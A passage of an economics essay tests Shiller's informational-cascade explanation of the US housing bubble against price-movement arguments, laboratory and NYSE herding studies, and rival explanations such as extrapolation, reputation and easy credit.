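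Shiller supposes that each person has some information about whether housing is a terrific investment, and that it is right 60 per cent of the time. If everyone could share this information at a national town meeting, the errors would average out. Instead, people decide one after another and reveal their conclusions only by buying. Suppose that houses are really a poor investment. The first person, A, still has a 40 per cent chance of concluding that they are a good one and paying a high price. B may then toss a coin and buy too, even if his own information is unfavourable. As others buy at rising prices, more people decide that the buyers' information outweighs their own. Shiller reports that a group like this reaches the wrong conclusion 37 per cent of the time.

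He then drops the assumption that everyone is rational. He adds that real people react emotionally, and that the National Association of Realtors was running a campaign to present housing as a reliable way to build wealth. He concludes that such a cascade clearly helped create the bubble. He also warns of a possible downward cascade, in which people become too pessimistic because they see others bidding prices down.

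The 37 per cent figure is the 1992 model's error rate when each private signal is right 60 per cent of the time, indifferent people flip a coin and the cost of adopting is fixed. Shiller assumes the 60 per cent for illustration and offers no evidence of how accurate home buyers' information was.

The sales campaign also fits poorly with the rest of the argument. If thousands of people heard the same misleading advertisement, their signals were not independent, and they could all have made the same mistake without watching one another.

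### Why rising prices matter

Shiller mentions rising prices but leaves them out of his calculation. Suppose a house is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and the price starts at 0.50. After A and B have both bought, a third person with unfavourable information values a house at 0.533. She buys if the price is still 0.50, which starts the cascade, but she has no reason to buy if it has risen by 7 per cent or more.

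Later buyers with bad information would not pay more than 0.533 either, because purchases made in a cascade reveal nothing new. The example is also extreme in assuming that the house may be worthless. If its value were 0.8 at worst and 1.2 at best, a price rise of just over 1 per cent would deter the third person. Actual house prices rose much more. *Reasonable People Did Disagree* (Gerardi, Foote and Willen, 2010) reports increases, after inflation, of 41 per cent on one index and 72 per cent on another between early 1997 and early 2005. Good public news may have justified part of that rise, but rational imitation of a few early buyers could not have raised prices that much.

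Shiller's defenders can reply that houses differ from shares. Glaeser and Nathanson (2014), in *Housing Bubbles*, describe several differences, including that house prices adjust slowly. Buyers and sellers trade houses one at a time after a long search, so nobody can look up the current price of housing the way they can look up a share price. Between 1980 and 2012, each extra dollar of price growth in a metropolitan area was followed by about 63 cents of extra growth the next year. At the height of the boom, it was followed by more than a dollar. Prices would not have been so predictable if they had already reflected everything past sales revealed.

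A price that adjusts slowly lets a cascade start. The third buyer in the example will ignore her unfavorable information and buy as long as the price stays below 0.533. But the delay can't keep the cascade going once the price catches up.

Houses are also hard to sell short. An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can borrow one, sell it, and buy another later to return to the lender. This rarely works with houses, because no two are the same. Someone who doubts the boom can stay out of the market, but waiting is also risky for a family that will need a home anyway. The public sees completed sales but not decisions to keep renting, so a cascade of buying can start more easily than a cascade of refusing to buy. Investors could still bet against the boom indirectly. John Paulson and Paolo Pellegrini made a fortune from a bet against risky mortgages in 2006, and investors could also sell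 short the shares of housebuilders.

Finally, a house is worth different amounts to different people. A family may pay a high price because it needs another bedroom or wants to live near a school. When people have such personal reasons to trade, the price may stop reflecting what they know about an asset's future value, as in the models of private values. These differences help explain how a mistaken price could last, but they also give buyers less reason to imitate each other. If a family may have bought a house to be near a school, other buyers should learn less from the purchase about whether houses are a good investment.

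These replies show that house prices could stay too high for some time, but not why rational people would go on paying more. Rising prices are easier to explain if buyers mistakenly treat every earlier purchase as independent evidence. After ten purchases, such a buyer would value the all-or-nothing house at 0.97 even if her own information were bad. Glaeser and Nathanson use similar reasoning for Las Vegas in 2005, where each newcomer may have taken the crowd of earlier buyers as proof that the city was an excellent investment. Shiller's remark that more and more people come to trust the buyers also fits this mistake better than it fits the 1992 model, in which confidence stops growing once a cascade begins.

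The rational model may suit property developers better than home buyers. Glaeser and Nathanson cite DeCoster and Strange (2012), in which developers copy one another because each assumes that the others had good information, and so they build too much. This overbuilding is closer to Chari and Kehoe's investment herds than to a price bubble, though the two can occur together. Americans built over nine million homes between 2002 and 2006.

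### Whether the experts were in a cascade

Shiller's argument is stronger when it concerns opinions. Greenspan was judging whether there was a bubble, not deciding whether to buy a house. The objection from moving prices does not apply to such judgments, because an opinion has no price that rises as more people share it. An economist who saw signs of a bubble, but knew that most colleagues were unworried, might reasonably have decided that they knew something she didn't.

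However, what economists wrote at the time does not look much like a cascade. Gerardi and colleagues reviewed research from the boom, mainly from 2004 to 2006, and found that opinions varied widely. Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research argued in 2002 that only a bubble could explain the surge in prices. The economist Paul Krugman warned of one in his newspaper column. Shiller himself compared the housing market in 2005 with the stock market mania of 1999. Other serious researchers defended the prices, and the most common position was to make no firm judgement.

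Many of those who made no judgement had reasons of their own. Economists learn as students that asset prices are roughly unpredictable, because investors would already have bet against any price that was obviously too high. They also disagreed about how to measure house prices and which rents and interest rates to compare them with. Gerardi and colleagues add that some may have kept quiet because they feared frightening the markets or damaging their own reputations.

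Believing that the market price is probably right involves some deference, since the price comes from other people's decisions. But economists published their evidence and criticised one another's reasoning, whereas people in a cascade see only what others chose. The column may still describe officials, lenders or members of the public who knew what experts had concluded but not why. The survey of research can't show whether they ignored evidence of their own.

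### Laboratory markets with moving prices

Cipriani and Guarino (2005) directly tested the objection from moving prices in *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*. In each round, twelve students took turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100, with signals that were right 70 per cent of the time. The price was always 50 in one version, while in another an experimenter changed it after each trade to reflect what the trade should have revealed.

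After two purchases, a student with a bad signal should value the asset at 70, so she would gain 20 on average by buying at the fixed price of 50. In the other version, the price would already be about 84, so she would lose about 14 on average by buying. The next table shows what students did when their signal contradicted a lead of two or more trades.

| Decision | Fixed price (58 cases) | Moving price (66 cases) |
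|---|---|---|
| Followed the earlier trades | 52% | 12% |
| Followed their own signal | 22% | 46% |
| Did not trade | 26% | 42% |

The remaining 12 per cent may not have been imitating anyone. In a third version, students saw the current price but not the earlier trades, and 24 per cent traded against their signals in the same direction. The difference was not statistically significant, but it provides no evidence that seeing earlier trades encouraged herding.

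Students made other mistakes when prices could move. They often declined to trade when the price was close to 0 or 100, perhaps because they stood to lose most of their stake if they were wrong. Some became contrarians, selling at high prices despite a good signal or buying at low prices despite a bad one. They did so in 19 per cent of the cases in which it was possible, whereas nobody did with a fixed price. Cipriani and Guarino found that the final price was usually fairly close to what it would have been if everyone had followed their signals. The average difference was 12 points, although it exceeded 30 points in 14 per cent of the rounds.

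Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2005), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets: An Internet Experiment*, ran a much larger test. Their 6,419 participants included 267 management consultants, and more than four in ten held or were working towards a doctorate. Each participant chose between two assets three times, each time in a separate group, usually of 20 people. One asset would pay 10 and the other nothing. Each person got a tip from an imaginary investment banker, and everyone knew how reliable the tips were.

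With moving prices, Drehmann and colleagues again found almost no imitation. In most versions of the experiment, the number of people who had just chosen an asset made no significant difference to the next choice, once the researchers allowed for the price and the private tip. The one exception depended on seven cases with unusually long runs. Yet people followed their own tips only about 50 to 70 per cent of the time, although in theory they always should. Contrarian trading was again the main cause. In one version, participants whose tip favoured an asset bought it about 85 per cent of the time when it was cheap, but only about half the time when it was expensive.

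This behaviour makes more sense if people doubt one another's judgement. A high price may mean earlier participants bought carelessly, so the asset is worth less than its price implies. Contrarians made money at extreme prices in versions where everyone had to buy one asset or the other, but lost money in versions where people could also stay out.

Contrarians pull prices back towards the middle, so prices in the internet experiment were less extreme on average than they would have been if everyone's tips had been public. Many prices were wrong, but the errors did not look like bubbles. The consultants behaved much like everyone else, so inexperience in business does not seem to explain the results.

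In both experiments, participants trade once in each round and receive whatever the asset turns out to be worth, so they cannot profit by reselling it to a later buyer at a higher price. The results are therefore good evidence against cascades when prices move, but they provide little evidence about bubbles that depend on resale.

Both markets also lack the conditions under which herding can be rational in theory. Cipriani and Guarino's later paper, *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets: An Experiment with Financial Market Professionals*, reports an experiment that made participants unsure whether anything had happened to the asset. Herding became more common, but by less than theory predicts, and contrarian trading disappeared.

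### An estimate from the New York Stock Exchange

Cipriani and Guarino (2014), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, looked for herding in a real market by inferring traders' private signals from the order of trades in one stock, Ashland Inc., during 1995. They used a version of Avery and Zemsky's first model, in which the dealer adjusts the price too slowly because he doesn't know whether an event has changed the share's value that day.

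If informed traders always knew the truth, they would ignore one another, and the number of purchases and sales would be enough to tell what sort of day it was, whatever their order. If their signals are unreliable, a run of purchases can make another purchase more likely. The data clearly favoured unreliable signals. According to the estimates, an event occurred on 28 per cent of days, and on those days 42 per cent of traders were informed and their signals were wrong 39 per cent of the time.

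That precision of 0.61 is almost exactly what Shiller assumed for home buyers. But few traders herd when the price moves, even slowly. On event days, an average of 2 per cent of informed traders with a bad signal would have bought, and 4 per cent of those with a good signal would have sold. On some days, these shares reached 11 per cent for buying and 29 per cent for selling. A typical herd lasted about 25 minutes.

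Herding was possible for at least some traders much more often. In Cipriani and Guarino's 2012 version, traders with weak enough signals would have herded by buying in 30 per cent of trading periods and by selling in 37 per cent. For seven other New York companies in the same year, the figures in their appendix range from about 15 to 27 per cent. These figures measure how often somebody might have herded, not the share of traders who did.

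To measure the effect on prices, Cipriani and Guarino simulated 100,000 days of trading with the estimated values. They compared the prices with what they would have been if informed traders had always followed their signals. The gap averaged 4 per cent of the asset's expected value over all days and 10 per cent on event days. When they instead compared the prices with those of a dealer who knew whether there had been an event, the gap on event days was 7 per cent.

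These percentages are hard to apply to the actual share price. The method does not estimate how much an event changes the company's value, because that can't be inferred from the order of trades. The actual price had a daily standard deviation of only 1 per cent, so an average error of 4 per cent within the day seems too large to take literally. The comparison is probably a better guide to how much herding slows learning in the model than to how many dollars investors overpaid.

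However large the errors are, they can't build into a bubble lasting months or years, because the model assumes that everyone learns the share's value before the next morning. The model also never produces an informational cascade, because even if every informed trader herds, the dealer still learns from the trades whether an event has occurred.

The estimate could also include trading that only looks like herding, such as when uninformed investors all need to sell at about the same time. Cipriani and Guarino tested two versions of the model that allowed for such patterns, and their estimate of herding did not fall. This makes the result more convincing, but it still depends on the model being roughly right about how traders reason.

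Most other studies of herding in markets look only for clusters of similar trades, which shared news can also produce. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026), for example, studies herding by small private investors, and most of what it finds is panic selling. It counts 126 days as days of high herding because it defines them as the tenth of days in its sample with the most intense clustering. That count does not show that anyone traded against private information.

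*Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) distinguishes traders who deliberately learn from others from those who merely respond to the same news or constraints. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that the two are still hard to tell apart in data, and simply assumes that traders give some weight to the market price.

### Rival explanations

Professional investors may imitate one another to protect their reputations. In a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, able managers tend to receive the same signal because their signals reflect the truth, while less able managers receive only noise. A manager who disagrees with the others therefore looks less able. Suppose half of all managers are able, all able managers receive the same signal, and everyone else's signal is random. If two managers who follow their own signals agree, the chance that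 either one is able rises to 60 per cent. If they disagree, it falls to 33 per cent. A manager may therefore join an investment she thinks is bad. This could explain why lenders and fund managers stayed in the housing market, but it applies less well to families buying homes with their own money.

Extrapolation is a simpler account, in which buyers expect prices to keep rising because they have been rising. Glaeser and Nathanson think such models are the most promising, and that fully rational learning explains little on its own. In their version, buyers use past price growth to estimate how fast the underlying value of housing is growing. They overlook that earlier buyers did the same, and that part of the growth therefore reflects those buyers' rising hopes. This mistake pushes prices higher still, which seems to confirm the estimate. The model also fits the momentum in house prices, which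 was strongest at the peak. The mistake resembles naive herding, but the buyers learn from prices and don't need to know who bought or why.

Other buyers may know that an asset is overpriced and still expect to sell it for more. Glaeser and Nathanson show how fast prices must rise for this to work if everyone is rational. They imagine a Las Vegas house that costs $300,000 in 2006, half of which is bubble. If the bubble has a 50 per cent chance of bursting each year and buyers require a return of 5 per cent, the price must reach $465,000 in 2007 if the bubble survives. By 2009 it would have to be $1.54 million. Builders would rush to supply houses at such prices, and few families could afford to buy. People can also sell shares much faster than houses, so this strategy suits share traders better than most homeowners.

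Easy credit can make people willing to buy without any imitation. A buyer might borrow the whole $300,000 price of a house from a lender who doesn't charge enough for the risk of default. If the house rises to $360,000, she gains $60,000. If it falls to $240,000, she can hand it back and leave the loss to the lender. Ignoring interest and the other costs of default, she expects to gain $24,000 even if she thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance of a rise. She would therefore buy even though she thought the price would probably fall. Glaeser and Nathanson consider the evidence that risky mortgages pushed up prices in many areas compelling, but argue that low interest rates alone should have had only a modest effect.

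But easy credit needs an explanation too. Gerardi and colleagues point out that mortgage investors knew in 2006 that they would lose heavily if house prices fell, but lent anyway because they expected prices to rise. Something else, such as extrapolation or imitation among lenders, may therefore have produced the optimism that made credit cheap.

### What evidence would tell them apart

All these accounts predict that many people buy while prices are rising. The accounts differ in what the buyers believe and what would make them stop buying.

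| Explanation | What buyers believe | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Informational cascade | Earlier buyers' information outweighs their own | People buy against their own information because others have bought, and modest public news stops them |
| Reputation | The asset may be a poor investment, but dissent is risky | Managers follow one another with clients' money but not with their own |
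| Extrapolation | Past growth will continue | Expectations follow past prices, whatever people know about other buyers |
| Riding a bubble | The price is too high but will rise further | Investors privately call the asset overpriced and plan to sell soon |
| Easy credit | Lenders will bear much of any loss | Demand rises when loans become easier to get, and falls when borrowers must risk more of their own money |

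Some evidence from housing counts against the idea that the boom was a fragile cascade. Baker's figures on rents, prices and empty homes were public in 2002, and warnings continued for the next four years, yet the boom went on. When prices fell, they took several years to reach the bottom. The slow fall is weaker evidence than the ignored warnings, because sellers who are reluctant to accept a loss can slow a fall whatever caused the boom.

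The regional pattern of the boom is harder to interpret. Between 2004 and 2006, prices rose by more than 50 per cent in Phoenix but by only 17 per cent in Albuquerque, and in Fort Collins they fell in real terms. Different local cascades could produce these contrasts, but so could differences in lending or land supply. Glaeser and Nathanson also cite evidence that the boom spread from the coast to neighbouring inland areas. People there may have learned from their neighbours' purchases, or they may have compared prices and decided that their own area was cheap.

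A better test would vary what buyers know about one another while keeping the price and loan terms the same. Researchers could ask people looking for a home what they expected prices to do, then tell a randomly chosen half how many homes had recently sold nearby. If the sales figures made people with pessimistic expectations more willing to buy, that would be evidence that they learned from others' choices. To find a cascade, the researchers would also have to show that those people would have bought even if their own information had been as unfavorable as buyers' private information usually gets.
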